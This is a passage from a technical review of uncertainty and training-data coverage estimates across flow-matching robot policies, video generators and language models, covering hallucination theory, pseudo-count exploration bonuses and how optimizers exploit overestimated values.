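These results favour FLARE, but they come from its developers, and every network tested had fewer than 75,000 parameters. They don't show that a small random subset would work for an image generator with billions of weights.

### Generative uncertainty and velocity-field disagreement

Generative uncertainty (GU), which Jazbec and colleagues proposed in 2025, samples several sets of last-layer weights and compares the resulting images by their semantic features instead of their pixels. It fits a Gaussian to those features and uses the Gaussian's entropy as the score.

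Römer and colleagues adapted GU to robots. Each policy in an ensemble turns the same starting noise into a movement, and the score adds up the logarithms of the variances at every moment. They caution that a Gaussian may not suit outputs that fall into separate groups. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If two slightly different policies turn the same noise into movements on opposite sides, the Gaussian is centred on the obstacle and has a large variance, even though the two policies have nearly the same probability of going each way.

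Their own method, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares the learned distributions more directly. The mutual information between the output and the weights equals the average KL divergence from each member's distribution to the ensemble's average distribution. The average divergence between pairs of members is an upper bound on this. For two exact flow models that follow straight paths from noise to data, Römer and colleagues prove that

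$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb E_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\big\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2\,ds,$$

where u¹ and u² are the two velocity fields. The divergence is zero at s = 0, because both models start from the same noise. It then grows at a rate that depends on the difference in velocities and the difference in the slopes of the two log densities. On straight paths, the second difference is s/(1 − s) times the first, which gives the squared difference and its weight.

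To calculate the score, one policy generates a movement in ten steps, and at each step the other policy calculates the velocity it would have used at the same point. The method squares the difference between the two velocities, multiplies it by s/(1 − s), and averages the results over several noise samples and over both choices of which policy generates the movement. If both policies go left half the time and right half the time, their velocities match and the score is zero, however varied the movements are. A simpler score is the distance between movements that the policies generate independently, but it would be large in this case because one policy would often go left while the other went right.

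The size of a VFD score is hard to interpret. The mutual information for two members cannot exceed 1 bit, but the divergence between them has no limit, so the bound can be very loose. The last of the ten steps also carries 47% of the total weight. VFD may still rank situations well, and most of the robot tests measure only rankings.

### Video: separating the prompt from the model

*S-QUBED* estimates uncertainty from a video generator's outputs alone. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, have a language model write ten detailed versions of a prompt such as "a cat doing something", and then generate ten videos from each. They convert prompts and videos into feature vectors and estimate the entropy of each set. With ℓ for the original prompt, Z for a detailed one and V for the video, they write

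$$h(V\mid\ell)=h(V\mid Z)+h(Z\mid\ell).$$

They call the last term aleatoric because it reflects how vague the prompt is. They treat h(V | Z), the variety among videos from one detailed prompt, as epistemic.

The equation is wrong as a formula for the entropy of the video, because its right side is the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt. Suppose the language model produces two wordings equally often and the generator makes the same video from both. The formula then gives 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it from the prompts, even though the video never changes. A correct formula would subtract the uncertainty that remains about the wording once the video is known.

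The epistemic term has a more serious problem, because it measures how much one model's outputs vary. Even a detailed prompt allows many correct videos, so varied outputs don't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. The term can also miss errors. In the paper's opening example, a request for "Jeff Einstein" produces a video of Albert Einstein. If the model did this every time, the epistemic term would be low.

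Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED on Cosmos-Predict2, an open video generator, with prompts from two large video collections. They measured accuracy as the similarity between the generated videos and the original video for the prompt, using features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text together. Higher total uncertainty was associated with lower similarity at the 99% confidence level in one collection and at 89.9% in the other. Among prompts with little vagueness, higher epistemic uncertainty was also associated with lower similarity, at the 98.3% and 91.7% levels respectively.

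The accuracy measure favours this result because a vague prompt has many correct videos, and most of them will look unlike the single original. Mei and colleagues also chose CLIP similarity from four measures because it correlated most strongly with people's judgments of how vague ten prompts were. None of the tests compared the score with what the generator's training data contained. The method needs 100 videos per prompt, which would take a lot of computation in routine use.

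### Robot policies and the demonstration count

Robot policies are the hardest test because a score has to predict whether the robot completes its task, which is an event outside the model. Coverage estimates are also easier to check for robot policies, since researchers know how many demonstrations they supplied for each task.

SmolVLA is a vision-language-action policy with about 550 million parameters. It receives two camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position, and uses flow matching to generate the next 50 actions, each with seven numbers. Römer and colleagues tested it on ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator. At first the training data included demonstrations of only three of these tasks and of 30 others, and the policy received more demonstrations over 15 rounds.

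Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the experiment and added a score that needs only one policy. It compares a new observation with the starting observations of the training demonstrations, using features from inside the policy:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z).$$

Here z contains the new observation's features, and Z contains the demonstrations' features. The kernel k is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance, and K contains its values for every pair of demonstrations. The score is close to 1 when the observation is far from all the demonstrations. If n demonstrations match the observation exactly and no others are near, the score is λ/(n + λ), so it effectively counts matching demonstrations, as the elliptical score does.

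The table shows the rank correlation between each score and SmolVLA's failure rate on each task. A value of 1 means the score ranked the tasks in exactly the same order as their failure rates. Römer and colleagues averaged over all 15 rounds, and Keller and colleagues over two stages of training.

| Score | Policies needed | Römer and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
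| Generative uncertainty | 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Distance between sampled actions | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DECU, adapted to flows | 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Variety of one policy's actions | 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Entropy of language tokens | 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Kernel score, vision-language features | 1 | not tested | 0.77 |
| Kernel score, action features | 1 | not tested | 0.75 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0 | not tested | 0.82 |

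VFD predicted failure better than the other ensemble scores, and the kernel scores matched it with half as many policies. DECU may have done poorly partly because its score is capped, so two policies can score close to ln 2 whether they differ moderately or greatly.

The count of demonstrations alone did at least as well as any of the scores. Before the policy received more data, it almost always failed the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the other three. At that stage, the count had a rank correlation of 0.94 with failure. A good result on this test therefore shows mainly that a score can separate tasks that are in the data from tasks that are not. This is useful in deployment, where a robot may face a new task that isn't in any list of counts, but it is much easier than predicting which attempts at a familiar task will fail.

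The variety of one policy's actions also followed the count at first, with a rank correlation of 0.64, because they varied more on tasks the policy had never seen. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD's correlation with the count was 0.82, so variety does not reliably track missing data.

The scores predicted failure less well for the two larger policies that Römer and colleagues tested. VFD's correlation with failure was 0.53 for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters, and 0.44 for FastWAM, which has six billion and also learns to predict video. These policies differ from SmolVLA in design as well as size, so size may not be the cause. VFD's correlation was still 0.05 to 0.17 higher than that of GU, the next best score, on all three policies.

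### Predicting failure within a task

Keller and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank different starting positions of the same task. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.61 for the kernel score on action features, 0.57 for the kernel score on vision-language features, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. Much of the difficulty comes from chance, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated attempts from the same starting position, and no score computed only from that position can predict this variation.

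They then changed the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera, rewording the instruction or dimming the light. With these changes, the AUROC for predicting failure within a task rose to 0.79 and 0.76 for the two kernel scores and 0.75 for VFD. The scores therefore help predict failure when something visible has changed.

Some changes combined familiar inputs in an unfamiliar way. In one test, the robot received the instruction for another task, whose objects were missing from the scene. Separate kernel scores for the images and the instruction had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, because each input was familiar on its own. The kernel scores for the whole policy detected the mismatch with AUROCs of 0.93 and 1.00, and VFD detected it with 0.97.

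A score for the whole input can also miss a change that is obvious in one part of it. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, the kernel score on vision-language features stayed at 0.50, probably because only eight of its 2,888 input numbers describe the robot's state. A kernel score that used only those eight numbers detected the error in every case.

Detecting a change does not show how much harm it will do. The kernel score on action features almost perfectly detected some changes that reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others that caused complete failure. Moving or rotating objects was harder to detect but reduced the success rate by about 40 points.

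### Alarms during a movement, and requests for data

Römer and colleagues tested VFD as a failure alarm while the robot was moving. They set each threshold using only successful attempts and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. VFD averaged 72% across a simple simulated pushing task, altered LIBERO tasks and a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The best alternative, a normalizing flow fitted to features of the observations, averaged 64%.

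The difference came largely from false alarms. VFD wrongly flagged 19% of successful attempts, the normalizing flow 42%, and random network distillation 46%. The last two respond to anything unfamiliar in the observation, while VFD responds only if the unfamiliarity makes the policies choose different movements. VFD may not have this advantage over the kernel scores, which also use the policy's own features. Nobody has compared them with VFD as alarms. VFD's warnings were often late, and it averaged only 60% on a measure that also rewards early warnings.

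Both groups used the scores to choose which demonstrations to collect next. On the real arm, Römer and colleagues reached 47% average success after 150 new demonstrations chosen with VFD, and at most 39% with other methods. In Keller and colleagues' simulation, success after 75 requests was 65.7% with the kernel score on vision-language features, 64.4% with GU, 61.9% with VFD and 54.7% with random choice. Three runs per method are too few to rank the top three methods. Part of the gain over random choice came from avoiding duplicates, because a request could return a demonstration already in the dataset. All 75 requests returned a new demonstration with the kernel score, compared with about 46 with random choice.

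### Which scores scale

| Score | What it needs | Largest model in these tests | Comparison with known training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Gradients at every denoising step | Under 75,000 parameters | Empty space between clusters |
| S-QUBED | 100 videos per prompt | Cosmos-Predict2 | None |
| VFD | A second policy | 6 billion parameters | Tasks with and without demonstrations |
| Kernel score | One pass over the training observations | 550 million parameters | Tasks, and deliberately altered inputs |

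For robot policies, a distance in the policy's own late features currently gives the best results for the computing time it takes. Scoring 500 starting positions on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the kernel score, which is one such distance, and 38.8 minutes with VFD. Over 15 rounds of data collection, the kernel score added about 15 minutes of computing and VFD added about 15 hours, including training the second policy. But like other feature distances, the kernel score is vulnerable to feature collapse.

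VFD has had more demanding tests, on larger policies and a real robot, and some of the time it adds can be avoided. On the real arm, VFD with two policies had a balanced accuracy of 73%, and each decision took about 1.5 times as long as without VFD. Replacing the second policy with a copy of the first that had small random changes to its weights, and taking fewer samples, cut this to 1.2 times but lowered accuracy to 68%. Using four policies raised accuracy to 78%, but decisions took 2.5 times as long.

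Handing a task to a more capable helper is still largely untested. Keller and colleagues used a stronger policy in place of a human helper, and handovers happened only before the robot started to move. In the tests with altered inputs, the stronger policy had been trained on the same kinds of change, so the results don't show whether a handover would help with a kind of failure new to both policies.

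Video generators lack even a basic test of whether an uncertainty score detects known gaps in the training data. Mei and colleagues describe a suitable test as a thought experiment, in which a model trained only on videos of cats and dogs is asked for a lion. Researchers could train such a model and check whether its uncertainty score rises for lions but stays low when the request is for a cat and many different actions would be correct.

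## Language models and the coverage of their training text

Text is easier to search than video. When a language model's training corpus is public, researchers can count how often any phrase occurs in it and compare the model's answers with this literal measure of coverage.

### Looking up phrases in a corpus

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. To count n-grams without rereading the corpus each time, researchers build a *suffix array*, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there. For "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog", "the dog". Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like the two entries here that begin with "the". One search finds the phrase's first entry and another finds its last,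 which gives the count. Each step halves the remaining list, so each search takes about 40 steps in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens.

Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models answer questions less accurately when the people or things involved are rare in the training text. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) asked whether counts from the training text can also identify individual hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They used the RedPajama corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens and two models trained on it, with three and seven billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model has to answer from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

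The counts alone were weak predictors of correctness. For the larger model, the average count of a question's n-grams predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and did not predict it at all on CoQA. The average log-probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor on all three. The researchers then trained small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be correct half the time.

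| Questions | Threshold on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree, log-probabilities and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

Only the gain on NQ-Open is large, and it is uncertain because accuracy there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 13 percentage points. Some of the errors the counts caught had little to do with knowledge. One branch of a decision tree isolated 57 wrong outputs, and the examples that Zhang and colleagues print from it contain only the label that introduces a question in the prompt. A simple format check would have caught those examples too.

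Averaging n-gram counts also hides the part of a question that matters. For example, one question is which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. "Manifesto", a three-token n-gram, appears about 1.6 million times in the corpus, and "21, 1848" appears about 4,600 times. An average over the question's n-grams mostly reflects the first count, and neither count measures how often the corpus names the authors.

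### Facts that appear only once

Counts can be more informative about a model's overall error rate than about a single answer. Suppose a corpus states people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about people it mentions only once. The Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people the corpus never mentions. A model that imitates the source well should therefore make about 20% of its statements about such people. But the corpus doesn't contain their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

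Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this argument into a theorem by relating generation to classification. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test set takes half its statements from the source of the training data, which contains no errors, and half at random from E. The language model can serve as a classifier on this test by accepting a statement if the probability it assigns is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_c is its error rate as a classifier, then

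$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_c-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training source that it accepts.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The two halves of the test set have equal weight, so 2 err_c is the share of errors the classifier accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model generates any rejected statement, whether an error or valid. The model gives each rejected valid statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so these statements contribute at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities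 of generating accepted and rejected errors sum to err, so 2 err_c ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

If the training data never mention a person, the classifier cannot tell the 365 possible dates apart. If it accepts a fraction f of them, it wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − f and wrongly accepts a false one with probability about f, so it is wrong half the time whatever f is. If such people make up 20% of the test, err_c is at least 10%, and twice err_c is at least 20%.

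The full theorem also allows for a finite sample. With N training statements, of which a share s concern people mentioned once, and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

For s = 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million statements and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to s, so the bound cannot be much higher.

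The facts counted in the 20% each appear once in the training data, and a model may well recall them. They matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing from the data. The 20% is a share of statements rather than of people. If 2,000 people appear once and 800 people appear ten times each, 20% of the 10,000 statements are single mentions, but 71% of the people are mentioned only once.

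The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. It also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way and that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when facts have several wordings or the data contain errors. Applying the theorem to a real corpus would also require deciding when two sentences state the same fact, which cannot be done by counting exact strings.

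The remaining condition, calibration, limits the result to base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the training text, and this tends to keep δ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Later training can make a model give that answer more often, though Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

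### Experiments with repeated facts

A *monofact* is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how monofacts relate to false statements by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on statements that list an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose roughly linearly from 0 to about 50%.

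That is half the monofact rate, which is consistent with the theorem only if miscalibration makes up the difference. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate, but Miao and Kearns used the bound to choose what to vary and did not check whether the inequality held. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies and tried to reduce hallucination by making calibration worse. In a training set with 28% monofacts, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest model, T5-Small, hallucinated about 40% less. The timing that worked depended on the architecture. Two GPT-2 models hallucinated more with late repetition but 8% to 10% less with early repetition.

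The repeated examples contain no new information, but Miao and Kearns suggest that they make the model more likely to generate facts it has learned with confidence, and so less likely to generate guesses. However, T5-Small's accuracy when prompted for particular facts levelled off after the repetition, when it would otherwise have kept improving slowly. A count can therefore rise, and hallucination fall, without the model learning any more facts.

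### The coverage profile

Another use of the word "coverage" concerns what a model can produce if it has many attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best. This works if a good response is reasonably likely to be among the N. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the *coverage profile* as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

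where π is the source of good responses, π̂ is the model, x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the source. The profile is the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that the success of best-of-N depends on it. If Cov_N is low, about N samples are enough to do nearly as well as the source, and if it is high they are not.

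Suppose every question has one right answer, which the source always gives, and compare two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 5% on every question | 90% on four questions in five, one in a million on the rest |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Success with one attempt | 5% | 72% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Success with the best of 100 | 99% | 80% |

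Model B scores better on cross-entropy and is the right choice for a single attempt, but it is the wrong choice for a hundred. Cross-entropy is an average of log-probabilities, so it cannot distinguish moderate difficulty on every question from near-impossibility on a few. The coverage profile measures how often the difficulty exceeds a limit set by the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in small models trained on a graph reasoning task. Cross-entropy and the coverage profile predicted success about equally well for small N, but the profile was better for large N. The profile sometimes got worse during training while the usual measure of the models' fit to the data kept improving.

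Two features of cross-entropy make it misleading here. It adds up over the tokens of a response, so it tends to grow with length, while in these experiments the final coverage profile did not depend on length. A single omission can also make it infinite. If an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 does not occur in 500 training examples, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. Cross-entropy is then infinite, but the coverage profile is at most 0.001. Chen and colleagues describe this as a problem of missing mass, the quantity that the Good–Turing estimate measures.

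Developers generally can't calculate the coverage profile from data, because the formula needs π(y|x), the probability that the source would produce each response, and a dataset shows only which responses it did produce. The exception is when a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, developers have to use substitutes. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved versions of a model, and in their experiment it selected a better version for best-of-N sampling than the usual measure of fit did.

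Even if the coverage profile were known, it would measure how much probability the model gives to good answers, not data coverage in the sense of how much training text bears on a prompt. A model can have a good profile on a question that its training text never posed, or a poor one on a question that the text answers often. Chen and colleagues also assume that the training data contain good responses to the task at a reasonable rate. And best-of-N needs a reliable way to recognize the best response, since a flawed scoring rule will select bad responses that it wrongly scores highly.

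### Pseudo-counts on hidden states

Later training can try to make rare good answers more common, but it has to find them first. Several methods give the model a bonus for text it has seldom written before. Responses longer than a few words almost never repeat exactly, so these methods use a Coin Flip Network to count the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes as it reads or writes) instead.

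*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* does this while training a model on preferences. In each of three rounds, the model writes new responses and a small reward model ranks them against existing ones. Training then shifts the model towards the preferred responses, with a bonus for those with low pseudo-counts. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to reference responses, with a correction for length. The table gives each method's best round.

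| Model | Without exploration bonus | SELM, which explores without counts | With pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 22.2% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.9% | 34.7% | 35.5% |

The gain was clear for Zephyr and small for Llama. In Zephyr's last round, the average response became about 5% longer and the score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the bonus may have caused this, because lengthening a response is an easy way to make it differ from earlier ones.

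The paper derives its bonus from the elliptical score, with the hidden state of the prompt and response as the features. It proves that an elliptical bonus keeps total regret to about the square root of the number of rounds if the reward is a linear function of known features. It then replaces the elliptical term with 1/√(N + λ), where N is the count of a prompt and response, on the grounds that the two are equal in the tabular case. This is true for a single pair, but the elliptical term is smaller for a policy that spreads its probability over several pairs, because it takes the length of an average vector instead of the average of the lengths. For two equally likely pairs with equal counts, it is smaller by a factor of 1.4. The experiments tested only the coin-flip version.

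*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses pseudo-counts to train models to reason. Its method, MERCI, relies on the fact that adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the model has nothing to learn about how its actions change the state, and all the uncertainty is about the reward. MERCI treats the estimate of 1/N at each token as the variance of the reward there. In theory, the bonus should be the square root of the sum of these variances over the response. If each of 100 tokens has a variance of 1, the bonus is 10, whereas adding up the square roots would give 100. In practice, MERCI averages the estimates so that a longer response does not automatically get a larger bonus.

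MERCI also needs filters to stop the model from collecting bonuses for useless novelty. They keep only the highest-scoring tokens in a response, drop those that stand alone, and remove repetition, irrelevant code and rare characters. The Freeway agent had a similar problem when it stood still to watch new traffic patterns.

The bonus had a modest effect on mathematics problems. Across six benchmarks, it raised the average share of problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved at least once in many attempts from 65.8% to 67.4% with one standard training method (GRPO), and from 66.9% to 69.0% with another (DAPO). Before any reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 94.6% of the database-query problems in the Spider collection at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO raised its success rate with a single answer from 69.0% to 74.7%, but lowered the 16-attempt rate to 82.9%. With MERCI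 the rates were 78.0% and 85.6%, so the bonus improved both but reversed less than a quarter of the drop in the 16-attempt rate.

The most recent of these methods applies pseudo-counts to tree search, in which a model explores many partial solutions to a problem and returns to the promising ones. The search favours branches that have given good results and gives a bonus to those with few visits. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* points out that ordinary search treats two wordings of the same idea as separate branches, so a familiar strategy can keep earning this bonus when it is reworded. The paper calls this *count fragmentation*. It proves that, in a simple bandit problem where every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, counting the wordings separately leads in the long run to m times as much regret as counting them together.

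Using pseudo-counts in both training and search raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions from 27.8% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. Changing only the counts used in the final search, with the same trained model, raised accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 percentage points. The same change raised accuracy by about half a point on questions that required looking up documents.

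Shared counts may not explain the gains in the final search. The Coin Flip Network is frozen by then, so a visit to one branch no longer raises the count of any other. Its output reflects only how familiar a line of reasoning became during training. The theorem about regret concerns counts that grow during the search, so it does not apply here.

### What the pseudo-counts count

All three methods depend on hidden states to determine which texts count as the same. In the tree-search paper's own checks, branches that scored as similar on a separate measure of meaning tended to have similar pseudo-counts, but the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.36. In another check, training the network on one branch 16 more times raised the pseudo-counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered those of branches with different reasoning by 3.2%. Both changes were in the right direction, but the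 related branches' counts would have risen by 16 visits if the network had treated them as identical to the trained branch.

The network in the tree-search method is linear, so the method in effect uses an elliptical bonus on hidden states. Like the elliptical score, it overstates coverage for short feature vectors. It may also overstate coverage for hidden states unlike any it was trained on. Lobel and colleagues added a random prior to prevent this, but none of the three papers includes one in its count formula.

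Merging texts can also hide a difference that changes the answer. Two derivations that differ by a minus sign, or two prescriptions whose doses differ by a factor of ten, may have similar hidden states because they are otherwise nearly identical. During exploration, the result of such a merger is a missed idea. If a system used the same count to decide whether it had enough data to answer, it could treat an untested prescription as a familiar one.

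These methods count responses that the model wrote during later training or search, not text in the pretraining corpus. When that later training begins, a fact that appears on thousands of web pages can therefore have the same low count as one that appears nowhere. N-gram counts cover the text that the model learned from, but they include only exact matches.

### Questions that no corpus contains

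Even in the simple questions of NQ-Open, 21% of the 4-grams and 44% of the 5-grams never occur in RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens. One missing phrase is "asked king to send him", which contains only common words. In the n-gram study, Zhang and colleagues take these missing phrases as evidence that language models combine what they have learned instead of recalling stored sequences. This is weak evidence because the corpus could contain the same questions in other words, and the study did not look for paraphrases.

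Competition problems provide a better test because they are new when the organizers set them. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so a count of exact matches in its original training text for problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination would almost certainly have been zero. In the tree-search experiments, after training with pseudo-counts and with no search at test time, the model still answered those problems correctly in 58% of its attempts. It scored 63% on the 2024 examination and 53% on the 2025 one, both of which its training text could have included, but the comparison is rough because the examinations differ in difficulty.

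Two models can also have similar training text and differ in what they can work out from it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, in which case counting that data could not explain why only R1 answered correctly.

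Combining facts can also produce errors. A bigram model that has learned which actors appear with which films, and which films have which directors, can join these pieces into a film credit that never existed. Recombination works for arithmetic because a rule determines the answer, but no rule determines film credits. The complete statement has a count of zero in both cases, so the count can't be used to distinguish them.

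### Frequent associations and frequent errors

High counts can mislead as well. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models on 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi, but the mention of relativity suggests Einstein. Without web access, eight configurations of models from four companies chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

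A second test used 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance is short enough to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The training text surely has plenty about cars, car washes and short walks, so thin coverage probably doesn't explain the errors.

Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to frequency. In their mathematical model, a language model favors the common association over the correct one if the common one is sufficiently more frequent in the training data. But the mathematical model assumes that the decisive fact in the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. It therefore describes what happens when a language model ignores that fact, but does not show that language models ignore it. The tests support only the narrower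 conclusion that a language model can have a fact available and still fail to use it.

Measurements inside language models confirm that raw token frequency affects their predictions. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the output layer of each model they examined that encodes how common every token is in ordinary text. This direction strongly influences predictions when the context gives little information about the next word, and its influence falls as coherent text accumulates. The strength of that influence could serve as a sign of uncertainty, but it depends on how informative the context is, not on how well the training text covers the subject, so a long, coherent biography of an invented person would probably reduce it too.

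Some errors are common in the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that base models repeat mistakes from their data, and that later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The n-gram study found that answers with very high counts were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to stock phrases and memorized text. A phrase count also does not distinguish sentences that assert a claim from sentences that deny it. Pages that debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains have to state the myth, so each page adds to its count.

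## Planning and training against a wrong coverage estimate

A wrong coverage estimate does limited harm if a program encounters the affected input only by chance. It does far more harm when an optimizer, such as a planner or a training algorithm, compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The highest estimates tend to be too high, and the largest errors tend to occur where data are sparse.

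### Why search finds the errors

Suppose a program can choose between one well-covered action, whose value is correctly estimated as 1, and 100 actions with no data. The uncovered actions are all worth 0, but each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each uncovered action has only a 16% chance of looking better than the covered one. But the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 2.5 and is almost always above 1, so the program nearly always picks an action worth 0.

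A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from each uncovered action's score. In the table's last column, the coverage estimator wrongly marks one uncovered action as familiar, so the method does not penalize it.

| Penalty | Average score of the best uncovered action | Program picks the covered action | The same, with one action wrongly marked familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | almost never | almost never |
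| 1 | 1.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87% | 74% |

A penalty of 1 is too small because it matches the typical error of a single estimate, while the program selects an extreme error. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem of the wrongly marked action, which the program would still pick 16% of the time if the penalty on the others were infinite. With ten wrongly marked actions and a penalty of 2, the program picks the covered action only 16% of the time.

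These figures assume that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the value estimates. If the same feature of an action both inflates its estimated value and makes it look familiar, the wrongly marked action will often be the one that scores 2.5, and the penalty will help little.

Searching more actions also requires a larger penalty. With 10,000 uncovered actions, the highest score averages about 3.9, and a penalty of 2 almost always fails. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when a program picks the best-scoring of K candidates, the average overestimate is at most √(2v ln K) if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with variance v. For v = 1, the bound is 3.0 with 100 candidates and 4.3 with 10,000. The tabular penalty for bandits also grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

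### Extrapolation error in fixed datasets

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step. A common algorithm trains its value estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the current policy would take there. If the data contain nothing like that action in that state, the estimate can be badly wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. The error can go in either direction, but the policy favours actions with high estimates, so overestimates dominate. Each update then passes them back to earlier states. If every update adds 0.1 of overestimation and γ is 0.99, the total approaches 10.

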